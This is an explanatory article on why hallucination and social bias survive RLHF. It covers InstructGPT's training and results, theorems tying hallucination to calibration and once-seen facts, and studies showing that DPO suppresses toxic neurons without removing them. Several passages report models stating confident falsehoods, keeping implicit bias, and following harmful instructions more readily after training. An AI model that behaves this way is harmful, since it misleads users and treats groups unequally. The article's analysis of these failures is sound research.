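# Why hallucination and social bias persist after RLHF, and whether alignment is a solved problem

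## What RLHF does, and what hallucination, bias and alignment mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on language models that summarise text. The AI company OpenAI then applied it to GPT-3, its general-purpose large language model of 2020, and called the result InstructGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for customers of its programming interface, or API (*Aligning language models to follow instructions*, 2022).

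Most chatbot developers have since adopted some version of RLHF, but it has only partly fixed hallucination and social bias. Language models still state invented facts fluently and confidently, and they still treat social groups differently.

### From base model to assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Training then raises the probability of the token that did come next, and repeats this across an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. The result, called a base model, can reproduce grammar, many facts and the prejudices of its sources, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions. When OpenAI asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, GPT-3 continued with similar requests, such as one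 to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. That is a reasonable guess at how a web page with that first line might continue, but it is useless as an answer.

All training after pretraining is called post-training, and its first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, called "labelers", who wrote good answers to prompts. The SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some from the labelers. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 on these answers. At this stage the model still learns by imitating text, as it did in pretraining, but the text is different.

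Comparing answers is usually easier than writing them, so the next stage collects comparisons. For each prompt, a labeler ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. Ouyang and colleagues used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as a score. Training pushes the winner's score above the loser's, so that the gap between two scores tracks the odds that a labeler would prefer one answer to the other.

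A reward model's score predicts which answer people will prefer, so it reflects truth only to the extent that labelers noticed falsehoods and ranked answers lower because of them. Labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The reward model picked the preferred answer about 70% of the time for labelers whose rankings were not used to train it.

In the last stage, the language model is trained to raise this score. It answers prompts from a further set of about 31,000, for which nobody has written or ranked answers. The reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. A KL penalty, which grows as the language model's answer probabilities move away from those of the SFT model, keeps the language model from drifting towards answers that merely exploit flaws in the reward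 model. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in some of GPT-3's pretraining text, because without it the model got worse at several standard language tests.

This training took far less computation than pretraining. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computation at a million billion operations per second. For the largest model, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60. OpenAI concluded that the procedure mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had and has limited power to teach new ones.

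Developers have since modified RLHF. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model directly on preferred and rejected answers. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, lists DPO among the methods that need no learned reward function. With AI-generated feedback, another model compares the answers instead of people. Developers also train current models with outcome rewards, which depend only on whether the final answer is correct, as with a mathematics problem whose solution the developer knows.

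### Hallucination and social bias

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". *Hallucinations in LLMs*, a research survey by Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), also includes fabricated content with no reliable grounding. Under the two definitions together, a hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or that its source does not support. Some authors prefer the term "confabulation".

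A statement can therefore be unsupported by its source or factually wrong. Suppose a user pastes in a news article and asks for a summary. If the summary contains a casualty figure that isn't in the article, a checker needs only the article to find the error. Researchers call such tasks closed-domain. An open question comes with no article, so the answer has to be checked against the facts. OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, one of OpenAI's own researchers, and got three different titles, all wrong.

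The two standards can give different results for the same summary. A summary that adds a true fact from outside the article fails the closed-domain test, but one that faithfully repeats the article's errors passes. A model's hallucination rate on one kind of test is therefore a poor guide to its rate on the other.

Neither standard measures honesty, which means saying what one believes. Ouyang and colleagues saw no way to infer what a model "believes" and compare that with its output, so they instead measured truthfulness, or whether the model's statements about the world are true. They admitted that their two tests captured only a small part of truthfulness.

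Social bias also comes in two forms. Explicit bias is prejudice that a model shows when asked directly about a social group, for instance whether women make worse engineers than men. Implicit bias, which some papers call covert bias, is different treatment of groups that appears only in associations or decisions. A model might deny any difference between men and women and still rate a job application lower when it has a woman's name. A labeler who reads one answer at a time can recognise an explicit slur, but the lower rating is much harder to catch because each answer may look reasonable until someone compares it with the answer for the same application under a man's name.

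### Two senses of alignment

Alignment generally means making a model reliably act as its developers and users intend, within accepted norms. People use the word for both a narrower and a broader aim, and much of the disagreement over whether alignment is solved comes from this difference in meaning.

Ouyang and colleagues use "aligned" in the narrow sense, for a model that follows its users' intent. They count as intent both explicit instructions and what users take for granted, such as that answers be true and free of prejudice. As a working test, they adopted the formula from earlier research that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless.

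Even this narrow aim doesn't specify whose intent counts. InstructGPT learned from labelers who were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, from the researchers who wrote the labelers' instructions, and from customers, most of whom OpenAI had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues claim to have aligned the model only with these people, and they think it is impossible to align one system with everyone's preferences at once.

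Following a user's intent can also conflict with accepted norms. During training, labelers prioritized helpfulness to the user, and the finished model usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm. Ouyang and colleagues call this perhaps the model's greatest limitation.

In the broad sense, alignment means that AI systems behave safely even when they are more capable than the people who oversee them. This is difficult because a labeler can't rank two answers sensibly if she can't tell which is better. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that work on current models does not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems. They argue that it still gives clear feedback about what works, and that several proposals for aligning more capable systems use RLHF as a component. That is a reasonable case for doing the work, but success in the narrow sense is not evidence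 of success in the broad sense.

### What InstructGPT improved

The improvement was large, as measured by the labelers' preferences. They preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model, which has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full-sized GPT-3.

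On closed-domain tasks, GPT-3 made up information that was not in its input in 41% of answers, and InstructGPT did so in 21%. The common summary that RLHF reduces hallucination without removing it comes from this result. However, GPT-3 was a base model with no post-training, so the difference includes any reduction from SFT as well as from RLHF.

In the chart in OpenAI's announcement, which combines all model sizes, the rate of made-up information is 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for the model that had only SFT, and 17.2% for InstructGPT. The paper's figure for InstructGPT is 21%, but both figures are more than double the SFT-only rate. On this measure, all of the improvement came from imitating human answers, and the model that also had reinforcement learning did worse than the SFT-only model.

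This result is tentative, partly because reinforcement learning did not start from the SFT model in the comparison. That model had gone through the demonstrations 16 times, whereas the starting model had gone through them twice, with some pretraining text mixed in. The SFT-only model may also have invented fewer facts because it said less overall. In a separate test of offensive language, it was the least toxic model but also the one whose text followed the prompt least coherently, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it was giving very short or degenerate answers.

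The models rank differently on open questions. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. InstructGPT scored 0.413 on it in OpenAI's chart, against 0.206 for the SFT-only model and 0.224 for GPT-3. Automatic ratings in the paper suggest that the SFT-only model fell short partly because many of its true answers were uninformative. At the largest size, with a plain question-and-answer prompt, about 52% of its answers were true but only 27% were both true and informative, compared with 71% and 69% for InstructGPT.

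Those automatic ratings probably overstate InstructGPT's gains. In the conference version of the paper, Ouyang et al. thank two colleagues for pointing out that the ratings did so, and they changed an earlier claim that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3 to "more often". Human raters found a small but significant improvement, though not at every size. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than the GPT-3 model of the same size.

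Whether InstructGPT produced less offensive language than GPT-3 depended on the prompt. When asked for a respectful answer, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs. Without that request, the advantage disappeared. When asked for a biased answer, the largest InstructGPT model had an average toxicity score of 0.400, against 0.285 for GPT-3. Training had made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

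Social bias did not improve. Labelers marked answers that denigrated a protected group, which is explicit bias, but these were equally rare for both models. Ouyang and colleagues also used Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, two sets of paired sentences that can reveal a model's associations. They compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two sentences in each pair, using entropy to measure how evenly the probability was spread. A model with no preference scores 1 bit, and a split of 80 to 20 scores about 0.72. The largest GPT-3 scored 0.735 on Winogender and 0.410 on CrowS-Pairs, while InstructGPT scored 0.737 and 0.413, a negligible difference. When InstructGPT was asked to be respectful, its scores fell to 0.696 and 0.243, which means it became more biased by this measure.

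The measure is crude, though, because a low score shows only that the model strongly prefers one sentence of a pair, whether that sentence fits the stereotype or contradicts it. Ouyang and colleagues thought that the instructed models might be more certain of their output in general. The tests therefore give no sign that RLHF reduced implicit bias, and they are too crude to establish that it made the bias worse.

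The paper described the models as "neither fully aligned nor fully safe". Later models do better, but OpenAI reported in 2025 that GPT-5 still hallucinated, though significantly less than its predecessors. Why do some false statements and unequal treatment persist after training designed partly to remove them? What does this imply for the claim that alignment is solved, or nearly so?

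## Why pretraining produces false statements

Language models learn some of their false statements from the many mistakes in their training text. But in September 2025, Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech published a proof that a model should generate errors even if its pretraining text contains none. A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The proof shows that a model that is bad at telling true statements from false ones must also be bad at generating true statements.

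### Generating statements and judging them

Each statement in a list of plausible statements is either valid (in the set V) or an error (in the set E). |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in each set. By assumption, the training text contains only valid statements.

In the Is-It-Valid problem, a classifier has to label each item in a quiz as valid or not. Half of the items come from the same source as the training text, so they are all valid, and common statements come up more often than rare ones. The other half are errors, each equally likely to be picked. The share of items that the classifier labels wrongly is err_iiv.

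A language model can serve as the classifier because it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and invalid otherwise. OpenAI's result links the model's performance on this quiz to its own output:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error. The ratio |V|/|E| is usually small, since there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model and the text. It covers the statements that the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, and it equals the difference between their total probability under the model and their total frequency in the source of the training text.

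The factor of 2 comes from the classifier's mistakes on either side of the threshold. If the classifier accepts an error, that error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. Now suppose the classifier rejects valid statements that make up 30% of the training text, and therefore 15% of the quiz. If δ is zero, the model also gives 30% of its probability to statements below the threshold. Little of this can go to valid statements, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors, so the model generates them almost 30% of the time.

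The bound can be very tight, as an example with one birthday shows. Suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. At 1/365, every date falls just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. It correctly rejects the 364 false dates, but it also rejects the true one, which makes up half of the quiz, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also about 99.7%.

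### Why pretraining keeps δ small

The bound is useful only if δ is small. A model that always answers "I don't know" never makes an error, but its output is nothing like the training text, so its δ is close to 1 and the bound falls to zero or below.

A small δ is a weak form of calibration. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, just as a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance of rain. A small δ requires the model's probabilities to match the text only in total and at one threshold. Even a useless model that gives every possible statement the same probability meets this condition.

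Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because it minimises cross-entropy, the average over the training text of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text. Suppose that the statements above the threshold make up 70% of the text but get 80% of the model's probability, so that δ is 0.1. If we multiply the probabilities of these statements by a number s slightly below 1 and rescale so that the total is 1 again, the other 30% of the text gets a little more probability, and on balance cross-entropy falls. At s = 1, the rate at which cross-entropy changes with s is exactly δ in size. So as long as δ is not zero, an adjustment like this would improve the model, and training should find it if the model is flexible enough.

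This argument is about well-trained models in general, and a particular model might not fit it, but the measurements OpenAI cites support it. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Because calibration fell, the bound need not imply the same error rate for a post-trained model. Kalai and colleagues conclude that an aligned model should be poorly calibrated in this sense, because avoiding hallucination requires it to depart from the statistics of its training text, for example by abstaining where the text would have given an answer.

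### Facts that appear only once

Whether a base model makes many errors therefore depends on how hard the Is-It-Valid quiz is. The quiz is easy for spelling because a good model can learn the pattern that separates "Greetings" from "Greatings". Birthdays have no such pattern, so memorising a million of them doesn't help someone guess the next one.

OpenAI's second theorem covers facts of this sort. Each question c has one correct answer, which chance picks from a set of possible answers, and there is only one way to write it. The training text contains N examples, and each pairs a question with either its correct answer or "I don't know". A question is a singleton if the text answers it exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method then yields a model for which

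err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

E_c is the set of wrong answers to question c, and min|E_c| is the size of the smallest such set. The 2 counts the valid responses to each question, which are the correct answer and "I don't know". The term with N accounts for chance in which examples the training text includes, and it shrinks as the text grows.

Counting singletons is based on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher has seen 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, the singleton rate estimates how often a question will come up that the training text never answered. The correct answer to such a question had no influence on training, so we can treat it as if it were picked at random afterward, and no classifier can do better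 than chance on it.

Kalai and Vempala found the connection earlier, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), for statements that a model generates without a prompt. The 2025 theorem also covers answers to questions, including the option of abstaining.

Suppose that 20% of the birthday examples in a training text are singletons. Each question has 364 wrong dates, so the second term is 2/364, or about 0.005. If δ is zero and there are 100 million examples, the term with N is about 0.015, and the model must err on at least 18% of questions. With one million examples, that term is about 0.118 and the bound falls to about 8%. With 100,000, the bound is below zero, so the theorem gives no information. The rule of thumb in both versions of the paper, that 20% singletons mean hallucinations on at least 20% of birthdays, omits these corrections.

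The bound can hardly be improved when the number of training examples, N, is large. OpenAI's researchers describe a calibrated model that memorises every answer in its training text. When a question is new to it, the model matches the text's rate of abstention and otherwise guesses at random. With 100 million examples, it errs on at most about 20.1% of questions.

The same model has memorised every singleton and answers them all correctly. All of its errors are on birthdays it has never seen, and the singleton rate only indicates how many of those there are. The theorem therefore does not predict that a model will get a fact wrong because the fact appeared only once.

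The theorem also assumes that users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them. The error rate could be far higher on a test of obscure people and far lower on a test of celebrities. The theorem doesn't forecast the error rate of any particular chatbot either. That would require counting how often each fact appears in the training text, in all its wordings, and post-training can change the rate anyway. The theorem does predict that base models should do well on facts that appear again and again, such as the capitals of countries, and badly on details that have no pattern and that few pages mention.

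### Tests with controlled data

To test this prediction, an experimenter has to know exactly how often each fact appears in the training data. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, controlled this by training small bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. The training data was 10,000 records from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. By changing how often records repeated, they raised the share of facts that appeared exactly once from 0% to 100%. The share of false records in the models' output rose roughly linearly with it, from about 0% to about 50%. Stopping at 50% is consistent with the theory, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

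Four small language models, two T5 models and two versions of GPT-2, were then fine-tuned on invented biographies. These models too hallucinated less when the training data contained fewer one-off facts.

If calibration forces a model to hallucinate, making it less calibrated might help. Miao and Kearns tried this by repeating some of the training examples, so that the model became overconfident about them. In the smaller T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly level, whereas it kept improving slowly without the repetition. But in both GPT-2 models, which are more closely related to today's chatbots than T5 is, late repetition increased hallucination, and only early repetition reduced it, by 8–10%. The link between one-off facts and hallucination looks better supported than this remedy,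 although all of the evidence comes from small models and tidy data, and the experiments with biographies tested fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

### Errors on facts that the text does contain

A model can also fail the Is-It-Valid quiz because it represents the task badly. OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a chatbot model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" rather than as individual letters, which makes counting letters awkward. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and found the one D. This method would probably have helped V3 more than additional training text about the word.

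The bound also implies that if even the best possible classifier of a given design often fails the quiz, every model of that design must often generate errors. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two words before it, are an extreme example. Suppose one must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". A trigram model uses only "out of" to predict the next word in both cases. If the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

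The assumption that training text is clean is also false in practice. Models learn popular misconceptions and conspiracy theories from it, just as they learn stereotypes. Unlike invented birthdays, these errors often appear many times in the text, so a model can learn them very well. They are also easier to correct later, because labelers can recognise a well-known myth. OpenAI notes that post-training reduces some of these errors.

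Unfamiliar prompts also cause false statements. A model may wrongly answer whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier if its training text rarely contains the question in that form. Other questions are too hard for any computer. If an encryption system is secure, no efficient program can work out what an encrypted message says, so a model can only guess or abstain.

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied a more puzzling case, in which a model answers wrongly even though it knows the relevant fact. They wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a detail that ruled one out. For example, a prompt might describe a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and ask whether it was Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. A model may still choose Einstein because so much text connects him with relativity.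 They put 2,925 such questions to GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models in eight configurations, without web search. In the version that relied most on the models' own knowledge, error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%. Models made many of these errors even though they answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact on its own.

A set of 500 everyday problems gave similar results. In one problem of this type, a car wash is 50 metres away and the user asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. Error rates across the set were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. Hu and colleagues designed these problems to mislead models, so the rates do not indicate how often the models err in ordinary use.

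Their explanation is that a frequent association in the pretraining data can outweigh a detail in the prompt. They also prove a theorem to this effect, but it assumes that once a prompt has named two candidates, its other details do not change the odds between them, which is very nearly the conclusion. They defend this assumption as a description of cases where the two candidates rarely appeared together in the training text. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem, but the models tested had already been through post-training, so the results cannot show that pretraining alone is responsible.

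### Is hallucination inevitable?

The claim that language models will always hallucinate often rests on a different proof. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli used diagonalization, the technique Georg Cantor used to show that there are more real numbers than natural numbers. They list all the models of some class as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. They then define the correct answer to s₀ as something other than what h₀ outputs, the correct answer to s₁ as something other than what h₁ outputs, and so on, which makes every model wrong about at least one input. The list can include each model at every stage of its training, so more training doesn't prevent these errors. If the correct answer to each input is chosen to differ from the outputs of all the models up to that point in the list, every model is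 wrong about infinitely many inputs. They extend the result to every language model that a computer can run.

The proof is sound, but it establishes less than the paper's title suggests. Its "correct answers" are whatever the models did not output, and they need not resemble anything a user would ask about. A model can also be wrong about infinitely many inputs without being wrong often. For example, there are infinitely many prompts longer than a million words, and people type almost none of them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and concludes that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional", which does not follow. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues instead that unavoidable errors can still be extremely rare.

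*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) makes another dubious inference when it cites the proof as a reason to give models outside help, such as a system that looks up documents. Looking things up may well reduce errors, but a model combined with a search system is also a computer program, so if the diagonal argument applies to the model alone, it applies to the combination too.

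Much of the dispute is about whether "I don't know" counts as a hallucination. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) gives the example of an impossible task in which a model must generate a grammatical sentence that it is incapable of generating. Any sentence it produces is wrong, and the paper treats a refusal as a failure to complete the task. That is a reasonable definition of failure, but a refusal is not a hallucination in the sense of a plausible falsehood, since the model has stated nothing false.

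OpenAI's researchers describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, uses a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8, and says "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. More exactly, their lower bound on errors applies to models with a small δ (a measure of miscalibration), and pretraining produces such models.

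The counterexample settles the question in principle, but such a system would be a poor assistant because people want models to write sentences that nobody has written before. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) define innovation as giving any probability to statements that are not in the training data. They prove that, in Kalai and Vempala's original framework, a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. True statements are rare, so if the model spreads its probability over many new statements, most of them are false. If it concentrates on a few, it has no basis for choosing true ones.

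In this framework, a model therefore has to stop making new claims to avoid false statements, not just give up calibration. It can either repeat its training text or use an "I don't know" response that it learned from that text.

The result depends heavily on an assumption that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This assumption suits birthdays but not arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can correctly answer a sum it has never seen. Das and Srivastava themselves cite work by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, who proved in another formal setting that a program can learn from valid examples alone to generate new strings that are all valid.

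After pretraining, a model can avoid a false statement about an arbitrary fact it has not learned only by looking the fact up or abstaining. Das and Srivastava add that feedback on a model's output may reduce hallucination even if the model keeps producing new statements. Post-training provides such feedback, but most of the popular tests developers use to compare models give no credit for "I don't know".

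## What preference training can and cannot change in a model

Preference training favours true answers only to the extent that people favour them when comparing responses. A short derivation shows how large the resulting change is and why training leaves some false statements and stereotypes almost unchanged.

### From comparisons to rewards

The standard assumption is that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that resembles the one behind chess ratings. Every answer has a reward, r, and the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b depends only on the gap between their rewards:

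P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal rewards, people pick each of them half the time. With a gap of 1, they pick the one with the higher reward about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, about 88%. The odds in favour of a over b are e^(r(a) − r(b)).

The reward model learns by making the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt would change none of the predictions, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) points out. A reward of 5 therefore means only that people would usually pick the answer over one with a reward of 3.

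### The optimum under a KL penalty

In the reinforcement learning stage, training looks for the model π that maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref is the starting model, usually the SFT model. The KL term is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over answers from the model being trained, and β sets the weight of this penalty. Without it, the model would score best by always giving the highest-scoring answer. The penalty therefore also preserves variety, as Rafailov and colleagues note.

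To find the optimum, fix a prompt and raise the probability of one answer slightly. The objective changes at the rate r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − β. At the optimum this rate must be the same for every answer, because otherwise the model could do better by moving a little probability from an answer with a lower rate to one with a higher rate. So r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is the same constant for all answers to the prompt, and solving for π gives

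π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

The ∝ sign means we still have to rescale the right-hand side so the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof and describes the result as the starting model with an exponential tilt towards reward. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum, but it expresses the reward through the language model's own probabilities, so it needs no separate reward model.

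Dividing the formula for answer a by the formula for answer b removes the rescaling and leaves the odds between them:

π*(a|x)/π*(b|x) = π_ref(a|x)/π_ref(b|x) · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

If a and b have the same reward, the last factor is 1, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the starting model. Both may still become more or less common as other answers lose or gain probability.

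Preference training can't teach a model a birthday it never learned if neither the labelers nor the reward model can distinguish the right date from the wrong ones. All the dates then get about the same reward, so training can only change how often the model names a date at all. Similarly, if a model rates a job application slightly low under a woman's name, and labelers find this rating as acceptable as a higher one, training doesn't change how likely the low rating is relative to the higher one.

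The formula also implies that preference training never completely removes an answer the starting model could give. The answer's probability may become tiny, but it can't reach zero because the exponential of a finite number is never zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states this as a corollary for a model trained under a KL penalty. An answer that has zero probability in the starting model stays at zero, which fits OpenAI's view that RLHF mostly "unlocks" existing abilities.

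### An invented example

Suppose a user asks in which year two countries signed a minor treaty. The starting model gives a certain false year three times as often as the true one, or 75% of the time when it gives either. Some raters look up the date and always pick the true answer. The others don't check and pick it only 35% of the time, perhaps because the false answer reads better. These numbers are invented.

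If 30% of the raters check, the true answer wins 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.35 = 54.5% of the comparisons. The reward gap is ln(0.545/0.455), or about 0.18. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the true answer by e^1.8, or about 6, which raises them from 1:3 to about 2:1. The false answer's share falls from 75% to about 33%.

If only 20% of raters check, the true answer wins 48% of the comparisons, the gap is about −0.08, and the false answer's share rises to about 87%. Training has made the model less truthful, even though every rater who checked chose the true answer.

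| Raters who check | Comparisons won by the true answer | Reward gap | False answer's share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48% | −0.08 | 87% |
| 23% | 50% | 0 | 75% |
| 30% | 54.5% | 0.18 | 33% |
| 40% | 61% | 0.45 | 3% |

The results change so quickly because a small β amplifies slight preferences. A stronger penalty limits both the good and the harm that raters can do. With β = 0.5, the false answer's share would fall only to 68% if 30% of the raters checked, and rise only to 78% if 20% did.

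The example assumes that the reward model learns the gap exactly, which is optimistic. It would take roughly 500 independent comparisons to distinguish a 54.5% preference from an even split with reasonable confidence. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) notes that most preference datasets either have one rater per comparison or publish only the majority's choice. A reward model therefore has to estimate the gap by pooling comparisons of other, similar answers. The Bradley–Terry model also gives each answer only one reward, so it averages the raters who checked with those who didn't and loses the fact that those who checked all agreed.

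### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula describes perfect training, and real training falls well short of it. Chen and colleagues measured the gap using ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which a model gives the preferred answer at least as much probability as the rejected one. Most of the preference-trained models they tested scored below 60% on common datasets. On one dataset, a DPO model called Zephyr 7B scored 42%, whereas perfect training would have given 99% for a typical value of β. Part of the reason is that people often prefer longer answers, which have lower probabilities. But even after a correction for length, Zephyr scored only 54%.

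Chen and colleagues also tracked three models during DPO training on a dataset of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. They report that when one of them, Pythia 2.8B, did best on held-out comparisons, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the starting model ranked wrongly. DPO had mostly widened the margin in pairs that were already in the right order.

The reason is that DPO's loss for each pair, −log σ(β · s), depends only on s, which is how far the log-odds have moved towards the preferred answer since the start of training. The loss can therefore fall a long way while the rejected answer remains more probable. If the rejected answer starts out e^c times as probable, the order reverses only when the loss drops below −log σ(βc). For the invented treaty, c is ln 3, so at β = 0.1 the loss has to fall only from 0.69 to 0.64. But the probability of a long answer is a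 product of hundreds of token probabilities, so c can be much larger. With c = 50 and the same β, the loss would have to fall to 0.007. Chen and colleagues indeed found that the pairs that were hard to learn were substantially longer than the easy ones.

They don't treat ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. At first, a model's answers improved along with its ranking accuracy, but later the accuracy kept rising while another model, acting as judge, rated the answers lower, which gives developers a good reason to stop training early. The experiments also used DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, while PPO learns from answers that the model itself produces. Other researchers had observed that DPO can lower the probability of both answers in a pair and shift it to answers that no rater has seen. The formula therefore predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

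Some recipes also weaken or drop the KL penalty, though most papers on reinforcement learning keep it, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). ProRL regularly replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training, which allows the model to move much further from where it started. But if two answers have equal rewards, the odds between them stay the same at the optimum of each round, even over many rounds.

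Even without a penalty, equal rewards do not systematically push the model towards the truth. Many current methods have the model answer the same prompt several times and compare each answer's reward with the group's average. If all the answers get the same reward, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

The odds can still drift, however. If the group contains two equally rewarded answers and a third, worse one, training reinforces both better answers, but it reinforces the more common one more often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward in itself pushes a model towards a few outcomes, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure. A false answer that starts out more likely than an equally rewarded true one could therefore extend its lead. In *Aligning to What?* (2025),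 Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues found that implicit bias against speakers of African American English barely changed under three training methods, including one that uses no reference model and so has no KL penalty.

### Does training remove a behaviour or suppress it?

The derivation concerns only a model's output. A model might stop insulting people because it has lost the ability, or because something now keeps it from using that ability. The second change is probably easier to undo.

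Early evidence pointed to suppression. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 medium, a small older model. Each of its 24 layers contains 4,096 neurons. When a neuron is active, it adds a vector to the model's internal state, which makes certain words more likely. They identified 128 neurons whose vectors promoted insults and obscenities, then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

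The toxic vectors remained after training. Every set of weights in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, where 1 means an identical direction. Many tiny changes together steered the internal state away from the conditions that activate the toxic neurons. When Lee and colleagues made seven of these neurons easier to activate, toxicity rose again to 0.458. This reversal is better evidence of suppression than the similarity of the weights, because small changes in weights can have large effects. Lee and colleagues suspected that the KL penalty made the changes so small and widespread.

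A later study, which shares one author with the first, confirmed that the weights hardly change but revised the explanation. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the experiment on GPT-2 medium and three newer models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. In the pre-DPO version of each model, they set only the toxic neurons to their post-DPO activity levels. This reproduced 24% of the drop in toxicity in GPT-2 but only about 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma.

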